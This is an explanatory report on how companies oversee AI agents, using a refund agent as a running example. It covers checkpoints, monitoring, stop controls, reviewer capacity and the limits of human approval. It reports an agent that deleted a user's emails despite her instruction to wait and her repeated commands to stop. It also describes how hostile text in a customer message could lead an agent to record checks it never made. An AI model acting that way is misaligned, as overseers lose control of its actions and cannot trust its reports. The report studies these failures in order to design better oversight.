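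Whichever rule applies, the system should record that the deadline passed. If it records an unreviewed refund as approved, the retailer will overestimate how many refunds a person has reviewed.

### SAFR, a proposal from Singapore's financial sector

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper it developed with banks, payment companies and financial technology firms. SAFR is an industry proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't predict what future guidance will require.

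SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which exchange a single structured record called the governance envelope. The envelope contains the agent's intended action, the reason for it, and the supporting evidence. If the retailer used SAFR, the envelope for the coffee machine would contain the $400 payment request, the claim that the tank was cracked, and the photograph.

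The first component, agent identity, checks that the request comes from an agent on the company's register and blocks refund requests from unknown programs. The controls repository holds the company's policies, legal requirements, product rules and any limits set by users. The disposition engine compares the refund with these rules and picks one of four outcomes. The audit log records the decision in a form that makes any later change detectable.

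The checkpoint can deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe an action. The retailer might deny a second refund on a fully refunded order, escalate the $400 refund to a specialist and auto-execute an ordinary $40 one. According to Fintech News Singapore, an action under "observe" goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring. That could suit a $40 refund to a customer who has already made three claims this month. All 2,000 daily decisions would pass through the checkpoint, and 240 of them would still go to a person.

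In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a post on a software vendor's website, Boksic (2026) writes that the engine weighs reversibility, the amount of money, the severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and whether the case is new or abnormal. These factors largely match the selection methods companies already use, so SAFR's main contribution is to apply them at one enforced point just before the action. Boksic quotes the white paper's criticism that escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors.

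A company can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. In native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. A gateway is easier to add to an existing agent, and it doesn't rely on the agent to submit its own actions. But if the gateway receives only a request to pay $400, the retailer would still need another way to send the specialist the photograph and the agent's reason for the payment.

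Hostile text in a customer's message could lead an agent to fill the envelope with a consistent but made-up account of checks it never made. Boksic says the white paper acknowledges this weakness. Boksic recommends comparing the account with an independent record of the agent's traffic. Boksic's employer sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound because the retailer's own logs show whether the agent opened the delivery record, whatever the envelope contains.

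Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and others contributed examples of using the framework in areas such as payments and wealth management. These examples are evidence that firms can adapt the framework to their work, but not that it stops wrong payments.

### Watching an agent that doesn't wait

In live monitoring, the damage from a fault grows until someone stops the agent. The refund agent carries out 1,760 decisions a day on its own, or about 3.7 a minute. Suppose a bad policy update makes every one of them a wrong $40 refund. If the alert takes five minutes to appear, the person on duty needs ten to understand it, and stopping the agent takes one more, the agent makes about 59 wrong refunds, worth roughly $2,350. The retailer can absorb that loss, but an agent working a hundred times faster would lose about $235,000 in the same 16 minutes.

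Financial regulators faced this problem before companies had AI agents. Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor all of their algorithmic trading in real time while they are sending orders. The article's second paragraph assigns this job to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge him. At the retailer, the equivalent would be for both the process owner and a risk officer to watch the refund totals, because the process owner may be reluctant to stop an agent that she introduced.

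The monitoring system has to generate an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a process for acting on the alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary, and has to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. Article 12 covers the "kill functionality", which lets a firm cancel unexecuted orders in an emergency but can't reverse completed trades.

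None of this applies to refunds, but the out-of-hours test is easy to run and worth copying, because an alert at midnight is little use if the only person allowed to suspend the agent can't be reached.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept trading after it should have stopped. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The software was conventional code with no language model, but the monitoring failures would be just as serious with an AI agent.

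When Knight updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The old code on that server no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending them. As with a refund paid twice, the system repeated an action it had already completed, but it did so thousands of times for each order. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

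Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display account limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

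The technology team then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

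Faster alerts alone would not have been enough. Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, so even an alert that took five seconds would have come after some 7,400 trades, and almost 90,000 more would have gone through if a person took another minute to react. A system this fast needs a limit that stops it automatically. The retailer could cap the total that its agent may refund in an hour and have the harness suspend all refunds at the cap. A person would then investigate and decide whether to restart the agent. The cap has to be high enough for a busy day, or staff will get used to lifting it without asking why the agent reached it.

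### The OpenClaw inbox

A stop command can also fail when someone is watching and gives it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to tidy her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. It began clearing the inbox anyway. She repeatedly told it to stop, in different words each time, but it carried on. She finally ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes by hand.

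Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's later message that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Yue explained that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the agent's earlier conversation to make room for more. She said her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

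All the reports rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the word "reportedly", and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* allows that the episode may not be real. The cause is also less certain than the headlines make it seem. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and that it had violated it, which doesn't fit her explanation. But her question repeated the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence of what the agent had in its context before she asked.

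On either explanation, her approval gate was only a sentence in a conversation. The agent's email tools worked whether or not she had approved anything. *DIR minified* has a good rule: "No prompt is a permission." A real gate would have kept the delete request in the harness until she answered, even if the model had forgotten her instruction. After the incident, the agent wrote her instruction into a memory file that compaction leaves alone. This makes the instruction harder to lose, but it is still text that the model may fail to follow.

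Yue's stop commands had the same flaw, since they were messages to the model that was misbehaving. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her saying that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current task, and that a user has to repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Yue had used the word only within longer messages. If the reply is right, OpenClaw had a working stop control and a specialist in AI safety didn't use it under pressure. Staff at a retailer would probably do no better. They need a button that works from a phone and cuts the agent off without involving the model, and they need to practise using it.

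### Stopping sub-agents too

An agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents, which may keep working after the first agent has stopped. Suppose the refund agent has started three sub-agents to clear a backlog, each with a list of payments to make. If an engineer ends only the main agent's process, the sub-agents can keep making payments.

It is safest to block the agents' actions before ending their processes. The harness gives the main agent and everything it starts the same run number, and the gateway to the payment system refuses any request with that number. One block then stops all four agents from paying, including a sub-agent that the engineer doesn't know about. Next, the engineer cancels the waiting tasks, so that no other process picks them up, and ends the agents' processes. Finally, someone has to check the requests that the agents sent without getting a reply,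 because some of those payments may have gone through.

For this to work, sub-agents can't have their own route to the payment system. Luo and Leon-Garcia would send tool calls and delegation between agents through the same controlling layer, where the company can block both. Stopping work is harder if the retailer's agent has passed it to an agent at another company, such as the carrier. The retailer can refuse further requests from that agent, but has to ask the carrier to stop the agent.

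### Delaying, undoing and compensating

A company can gain time by delaying when an action takes effect. If the harness holds every unreviewed refund for 30 minutes, about 110 refunds are waiting at any time, and staff can cancel all of them. In the earlier example, where the retailer took 16 minutes to stop a faulty agent, none of the 59 wrong refunds would have gone out. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days to arrive. But a delay prevents only the errors that a person or an automatic check finds before it ends, so it helps more with a sudden run of mistakes than with a single wrong refund that looks like all the others.

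A company can sometimes undo an action after it has taken effect. This is called *rollback*, and it works best inside the company's own systems. The harness saves the old value before the agent changes anything, and an engineer restores it if the change was wrong. But restoring the old value can erase a later change that someone made on purpose. Suppose the agent cuts a price from $49 to $4.90 at midnight, and a manager sets it to $45 for a promotion at 7 a.m. An engineer who then restores the $49 price will erase the manager's change. The rollback should first check whether the current price is still the one the agent set.

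Rollback can't undo effects that have already occurred outside the company. The alternative is *compensation*, a new action that makes up for the first one as far as possible.

| Agent's action | How to delay it | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a system setting | Prepare the change and apply it when an engineer is present | Restore the old setting, then repair anything that went wrong in the meantime |
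| Changes a price | Publish it at eight, when staff arrive | Restore the old price, and honour or cancel the orders already placed |
| Pays a refund | Hold the payment for 30 minutes | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Emails one customer's details to another | Hold the email for approval | Inform the customer and ask the recipient to delete the email |

Compensating for completed actions can be expensive. When Knight Capital finally stopped sending orders, it held unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Stopping prevented further trades but did not undo these positions, which produced the loss.

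Recovering wrong refunds afterwards can reduce the need for review. Suppose the retailer later finds every wrong $400 refund, spends $15 asking for the money back and gets it half the time. The average loss falls from $400 to $215. If 2% of refunds are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those, a review now saves $2.58 on average instead of $4.80, only slightly more than the $2 it costs. But the retailer is unlikely to find every wrong refund, because customers seldom report that they have received too much.

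Compensating for an agent's mistake also requires a person with authority. An agent that has paid the wrong customer may be working from the wrong order, and if it tries to repair the mistake alone, it may also charge the wrong card. It is safer to suspend the agent's access to that order and send the repair through the approval gate as a new request.

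## How many decisions people can review in time

The retailer's agent escalates 240 decisions a day, or 30 an hour, and a returns specialist needs about four minutes to review each one. How long the coffee machine refund waits for approval depends mostly on how much spare time the reviewers have.

### Arrival rate, review time and waiting

Thirty cases an hour at four minutes each take 120 minutes of work, so two reviewers can keep up only if neither is ever idle. But cases arrive at uneven intervals. Sometimes none comes for six minutes, and then four come at once. The reviewers lose the quiet minutes and have no spare time later to make up for them, so the queue grows without limit.

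With three or more, the average wait follows from a formula called Erlang C, after Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It uses these quantities:

- λ, the arrival rate: 30 cases an hour
- μ, the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour: 15, at four minutes each
- n, the number of reviewers
- a = λ/μ, the workload: two reviewers' worth
- ρ = a/n, the *utilisation*, or share of their time that reviewers are busy, which must be below 1

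The chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy is

**P = A / (S + A)**, where **A = (aⁿ/n!) · 1/(1 − ρ)** and **S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!**

and the mean wait before a review begins is

**W = P / (nμ − λ)**

With three reviewers, A is (8/6) × 3 = 4 and S is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so P is 4/9, or 44%. The team could close 45 cases an hour and receives 30, a difference of 15, so the mean wait is 0.44/15 of an hour, or about 1.8 minutes.

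| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (12% of decisions) | 2 | 100% | – | Grows without limit |
| 30 | 3 | 67% | 44% | 1.8 minutes |
| 30 | 4 | 50% | 17% | About 20 seconds |
| 42.5 (17% of decisions) | 3 | 94% | 90% | 21.5 minutes |
| 42.5 | 4 | 71% | 44% | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 (holiday sale) | 5 | 80% | 55% | 2.2 minutes |

If the agent starts to escalate 17% of its decisions instead of 12%, three reviewers get 42% more cases, but the mean wait becomes twelve times as long. The wait depends on spare capacity, nμ − λ, which falls from 15 cases an hour to 2.5. About a quarter of customers would wait more than half an hour. These are long-run averages, and a queue takes days to reach them when reviewers are this close to capacity. If the team starts each morning with nothing waiting, the mean wait over an eight-hour day would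 probably be nearer 12 minutes.

Customers wait only two minutes because specialists are idle for a third of the day. A process owner who cut a specialist to reduce that idle time would make customers wait longer.

### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any case, and that no case leaves the queue unreviewed. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are long. If the mean is four minutes, 63% of reviews take less than that and 8% take more than ten. If every review took exactly four minutes, the mean wait with three reviewers would be roughly half as long. If arrivals were more clustered, with gaps between them that varied twice as much, the mean wait would rise to about 4.4 minutes.

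Refund claims probably arrive in clusters, because one faulty batch or one late lorry produces many of them. If escalations double to 60 for one hour, three reviewers close 45 and leave 15 waiting. The last customer to arrive in that hour waits about 20 minutes. Once escalations return to their normal rate, the team needs another hour to catch up. If one reviewer is at lunch during the surge, 30 cases are waiting when she returns, and catching up takes two hours.

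A whole day's absence is worse. If one of three reviewers is away, the other two can't keep up at the 12% rate. At 17%, the queue grows by 12.5 cases an hour, and 100 customers are waiting by the evening. The process owner should therefore plan for the number of reviewers who will actually be at work.

Cases also wait less when reviewers share a queue. If the retailer gives each of its three specialists a separate queue with ten cases an hour, they are as busy as before, but the mean wait rises from 1.8 minutes to eight because one specialist may have four cases waiting while another has none. Sharing is harder when cases need different expertise, since a returns specialist can't take over a suspected fraud.

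The same arithmetic can test claims about how many agents one person can oversee. Banking Dive reports that the consulting firm McKinsey expects one bank employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents. An employee who is busy two-thirds of the time can review ten four-minute cases an hour, so each of 25 agents could escalate only one case every two and a half hours, whereas the retailer's agent escalates one every two minutes. McKinsey's ratio is plausible if the agents rarely need approval, or if supervising them mostly means monitoring totals.

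### How much time each kind of decision allows

Staff can review a decision before the agent acts only if the wait and the review together fit into the time available. The times in this table are rough estimates, since they vary between companies and none is a legal limit.

| Decision | Time available | Can a person review it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious card payment | Seconds | No, but a person can lift the block afterwards |
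| Send a large transfer to a new recipient | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the bank can hold the transfer |
| Pay a refund | Minutes to a day or two | Yes |
| Grant or refuse credit | Minutes for an instant online loan, days for a mortgage | Yes, except where the lender promises an instant answer |
| Sign a contract | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Make a planned system change | Hours to days | Yes |
| Make an emergency system change | Seconds to minutes | Only if an engineer is already on duty |

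Hiring more staff wouldn't let the bank review a card payment in time, because even with no queue, a four-minute review is far too slow for a customer standing at a till. The bank has to let the agent decide and choose which mistake it would rather correct later. Wrongly blocking a payment usually does less lasting damage than allowing a fraudulent one, because the customer can pay another way while someone reviews the case.

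*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, lists suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients as decisions that may warrant human judgment. Grouping them by what is at stake makes sense, but they leave very different amounts of time for review. A rejected mortgage applicant can wait until the next day for a second look, while the bank may have to stop a suspicious payment before anyone has opened the case.

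Long reviews also cause long waits, but there is often time for them. If three lawyers are busy two-thirds of the time and each contract takes two hours to review, a contract waits about 53 minutes on average. That is 30 times the wait for a refund, but it does no harm if the other side expects an answer next week.

Refunds can wait through even the 21.5-minute queue, although customers won't like it. When urgent and less urgent cases share reviewers, the harness can put the urgent ones first. The others then wait longer, so they also need a deadline, or a busy team may never reach them.

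### What review costs

The $2 cost per review assumed earlier corresponds to four minutes of work at $30 an hour. But the retailer pays its three reviewers a combined $90 an hour for 30 reviews, so each review costs $3 unless they can do other work between cases. With a 2% error rate and a 60% detection rate, this raises the smallest refund worth reviewing from about $167 to $250.

Human oversight can cost more than the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running a bank's customer-service agent, and tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, at 20% to 25%. At the middle of these ranges, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by about 36%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about 11%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need a person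 and each review is simpler.

The figures come from McKinsey's work with clients, and the firm doesn't explain how it calculated them. They leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so the 70% attributed to people is not a share of the total cost. The split also depends on the task. Generating code uses many more tokens, while for opening bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs.

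Oversight could make up a large share of the cost because tokens are cheap rather than because it is wasteful. In the firm's account-opening example, the full cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30 with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. The Business Times piece suggests judging a checkpoint instead by whether it catches serious problems and changes what the agent does, or only adds delay.

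### Two equally accurate agents, different amounts of review

An agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how many reviewers it will need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system searched the record, chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence.

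The researchers used half the cases to set a confidence threshold for each system. Verdicts at or above it stood without review, and the rest went to a person. The reliability of system and reviewers together is

**R = s·q + (1 − s)·h**

where *s* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *q* is how often those are right, and *h* is how often a reviewed case ends up right. The researchers assumed that *h* was 90%. They wanted 76% reliability, but picked the threshold with the least review that reached 81% on the first half, to leave a margin for luck. They then applied it unchanged to the other 375 cases. A system passed if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability was still at least 76%.

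On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. When one right verdict was compared with one wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, against 60% for GPT-5.4. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, even though people reviewed fewer of Sonnet 5's verdicts.

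At these rates, staff would have to review 98 of the retailer's 250 decisions an hour with one agent and 74 with the other. Keeping reviewers about 82% busy would take eight people with the first agent and six with the second. A company that chose between the agents on accuracy alone could easily overlook the cost of two extra salaries.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Both systems exceeded the target reliability, with estimates of 82.8% and 85.6%, because a system that states only a few different confidence levels offers only a few possible thresholds. Having so few thresholds can even reverse which system needs less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its verdicts were correct, yet people would have to review 61.9% of Qwen's decisions and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Chatrath and colleagues therefore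 advise comparing systems across a range of targets. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 shrank to about five points when they also counted correct verdicts as failures if the system had made a serious procedural mistake.

No clinician reviewed any of the escalated cases, so the 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, the share of cases needing review would rise to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. No amount of review would bring reliability above 90%, because the reviewers themselves would be wrong too often. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate at every workload, which is doubtful if attention declines under load.

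### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose the agent now escalates 17% of its decisions and the retailer still has three reviewers. The simplest remedy is to add a fourth, which cuts the mean wait from 21.5 minutes to 1.5 and costs $240 a day at $30 an hour. But the fourth reviewer would be idle for much of a normal day. The retailer also can't train a returns specialist in an afternoon, so it needs trained people in other jobs whom it can call on when the queue passes, say, ten cases.

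Raising the threshold until only 12% of decisions qualify adds nothing to wages, but 100 fewer decisions are reviewed each day. If those are refunds averaging $200, with a 2% error rate and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, the retailer loses about $240 a day that review would have saved. That equals the fourth reviewer's pay, so hiring her would save money if the average refund were larger. Some companies might let the threshold rise automatically whenever the queue is long, but someone could then flood the queue with harmless claims to get a fraudulent one through without review.

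Slowing the agent keeps every review, but people then wait for the agent instead of the reviewer. To bring escalations back to 30 an hour, the agent would have to handle 176 decisions an hour instead of 250. By evening, almost 600 customers would have no answer, and five out of six of them would never have needed a reviewer. Slowing only the kinds of request that usually need approval would be better. Slowing works best when the agent creates its own work, for instance by proposing price changes, because nobody is waiting for those. It may be the only safe choice when agents work much faster than people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can become overloaded before anyone can intervene.

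Reviewers can also work faster if the harness groups similar cases. A reviewer might spend four minutes on the first of ten claims about cracks in the same model of coffee machine and one minute on each of the others, taking 13 minutes instead of 40. But if such claims arrive every 12 minutes, the first customer waits 108 minutes for the batch to fill. If the reviewer wrongly decides that the cracks come from misuse, she also refuses all ten customers, and may overlook one whose machine has a different fault. Grouping only cases that are already in the queue avoids the extra wait but not the risk of repeating a mistake.

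For a long job, a person can approve the agent's plan instead of each step. The agent might propose to refund 200 customers whose parcels the carrier has lost, and the specialist would check the list, the rule and the total once. She would then have no chance to catch anything that goes wrong while the agent carries out the plan. Wang and colleagues traced the original fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 37 runs it entered while the agents were setting the task's scope or choosing what to do, and in the other 58 it entered later. Reviewing plans could therefore have prevented at most 39% of these failures, and probably fewer, because the 37 include cases where agents revised the plan partway through. The share could be quite different for refunds, because the runs were on benchmark tasks and a language model identified the faults. The harness should still hold the agent to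 the approved list and total, and send any departure back to the specialist.

A company can also have software review the escalated cases first and pass on only the doubtful ones. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They concluded that an independent checker could use such evidence to catch many of the failures, but they didn't build one to measure how many. At the retailer, a checker could compare each claim with the delivery record and clear those that match.

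The checker will probably save less time than the number of cleared cases suggests. If it clears half of the 340 daily escalations, it will mostly clear the easy ones. If these take two minutes each and the rest take six, the reviewers' workload falls by only a quarter. Staff also no longer review the cleared cases, so they will find the wrong decisions that the checker missed only if they review a random sample. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A retailer's checker is much simpler, and fixed rules that staff can read would avoid most of this problem. If the checker is another language model, reviewers have to spend some of their time checking its work.

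## Whether reviewers notice errors

Three specialists can review the retailer's 240 escalated refunds in a day, but the retailer gains only if they notice the wrong ones. As calculated earlier, reviewing a $400 refund pays for itself only if the specialist catches at least a quarter of the wrong refunds. The most direct measurement of the share of errors people catch comes from software development, where AI agents are most common, and that share is well below a quarter.

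### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user for permission before most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode a language model, the classifier, checks proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones, so the user no longer has to approve each action. Anthropic justifies the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with a trial that compared the classifier with people.

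A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

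Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

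Testers also did worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A specialist who handles a third of the retailer's escalated refunds reaches her fiftieth after about five hours. But fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who get through 50 prompts in a session may be the ones who click fastest.

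Testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so most of the failure was there from the start. The simulated reviewer who tires, described earlier, instead starts out making no mistakes. Breaks and shorter shifts might bring a reviewer back to a 17% catch rate, but at that rate reviewing the $400 refund still costs more than it saves.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people read plans more carefully. That is plausible, since a plan comes at a natural pause and permission prompts can come hundreds of times a day. But a user may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users notice errors. Reading a plan also doesn't guarantee that a user will notice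 errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

According to Anthropic, before the default changed, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips all permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode without checks.

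On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators will get an email before the default changes for their accounts. The trial figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the classifier works on other tasks in those apps.

### How far the trial applies to refunds

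Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison discusses the trial in a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that use hidden instructions.

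The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous, so they should have done better than reviewers usually do. It is unclear whether these advantages outweighed the lack of personal risk.

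Anthropic also studied real work, where users had something to lose. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the trial's findings, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits and tasks.

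The trial also leaves out two figures that a buyer would want: the number of different dangerous commands, and how often the classifier blocked harmless commands during the trial. If there were only a few dangerous commands, the classifier's 89% is based on only a few independent tests, however many people took part. The rate of blocking harmless commands matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

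A returns specialist has advantages that the testers lacked. Judging refunds is her job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer's job. She also has about four minutes, a case file and a written policy. But her task is harder in one way, because a wrong refund usually looks like a right one. The retailer shouldn't assume that its specialists catch only 13.6% of wrong refunds, but it has no good reason to assume they catch 60% until it has measured how many they catch.

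### Why a high approval rate proves little

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, and 97% looks like proof that nobody is reading. It isn't, because the rate depends on how many of the proposals were wrong as well as on how carefully people checked them. With *p* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of correct decisions blocked, as before,

**approval rate = 1 − p·d − (1 − p)·f**

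Suppose again that the retailer's specialists reject 12 of the day's 240 cases, an approval rate of 95%. Very different reviewers could produce that figure:

| Wrong refunds among the 240 | The 12 that reviewers reject | Detection rate | Wrong refunds approved | Correct refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Exactly the wrong ones | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 12 of the wrong ones | 30% | 28 | 0 |
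| 40 | 12 at random | 5% | 38 | 10 |

The first team is perfect and the third does no better than chance. A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell them apart, and all three would meet a target such as "reject at least 5%".

The same applies to Claude Code. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% reject far more commands than that reviewer would, probably because they often want the agent to do something different. Unlike the 97% approval rate, the trial is evidence of inattention, because someone knew in advance which command was dangerous.

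The retailer therefore needs cases where it knows the right answer to measure its own detection rate. It can have an expert re-examine a sample of approved and rejected refunds, or add deliberate errors to the queue. The approval rate is more useful when the retailer also has independent information about the agent. For example, if the retailer learns that a policy update has doubled the agent's error rate, but the specialists' approval rate hasn't changed, they are missing most of the new errors.

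### Reviewers of agents' code over seven months

A rising approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects on GitHub. The 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025, and most were of code written by four agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin.

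The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rates are much lower than 97% partly because GitHub lets reviewers comment without giving a verdict, so reviewers didn't reject the other 57.6% of changes in the last tenth.

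Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. The alternative is justified trust, meaning that the agents' code improved and reviewers noticed. All four agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They base their case for habituation on three comparisons, none of which is conclusive.

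They point out that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that someone whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers comment when they find a problem or have a question, so even one who reads every line would comment less if the code improved.

They also compared these reviews with reviews of human-written code in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human ones. By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the agents' rate, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These results are at least as consistent with agents improving as with reviewers becoming habituated.

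The most relevant comparison separates the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. If the agents had improved, approval should have risen with the date for new and old reviewers alike. The researchers found that it rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the 400 reviewers did no more than about 17 reviews each, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

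The study is good evidence that review gets lighter with experience, but only weak evidence that it gets worse. It would help to know whether approved changes contained more defects as reviewers gained experience. If they did, the extra approvals were a mistake. A retailer can test this more easily than the researchers could, by having an expert recheck a random sample of the refunds each specialist approved in her first and sixth months.

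The paper recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. Both take little effort, but an unbroken run is weak evidence by itself that a reviewer is missing errors. At a 2% error rate, a specialist would see 50 correct refunds in a row about 36% of the time.

### Hiring and lending decisions

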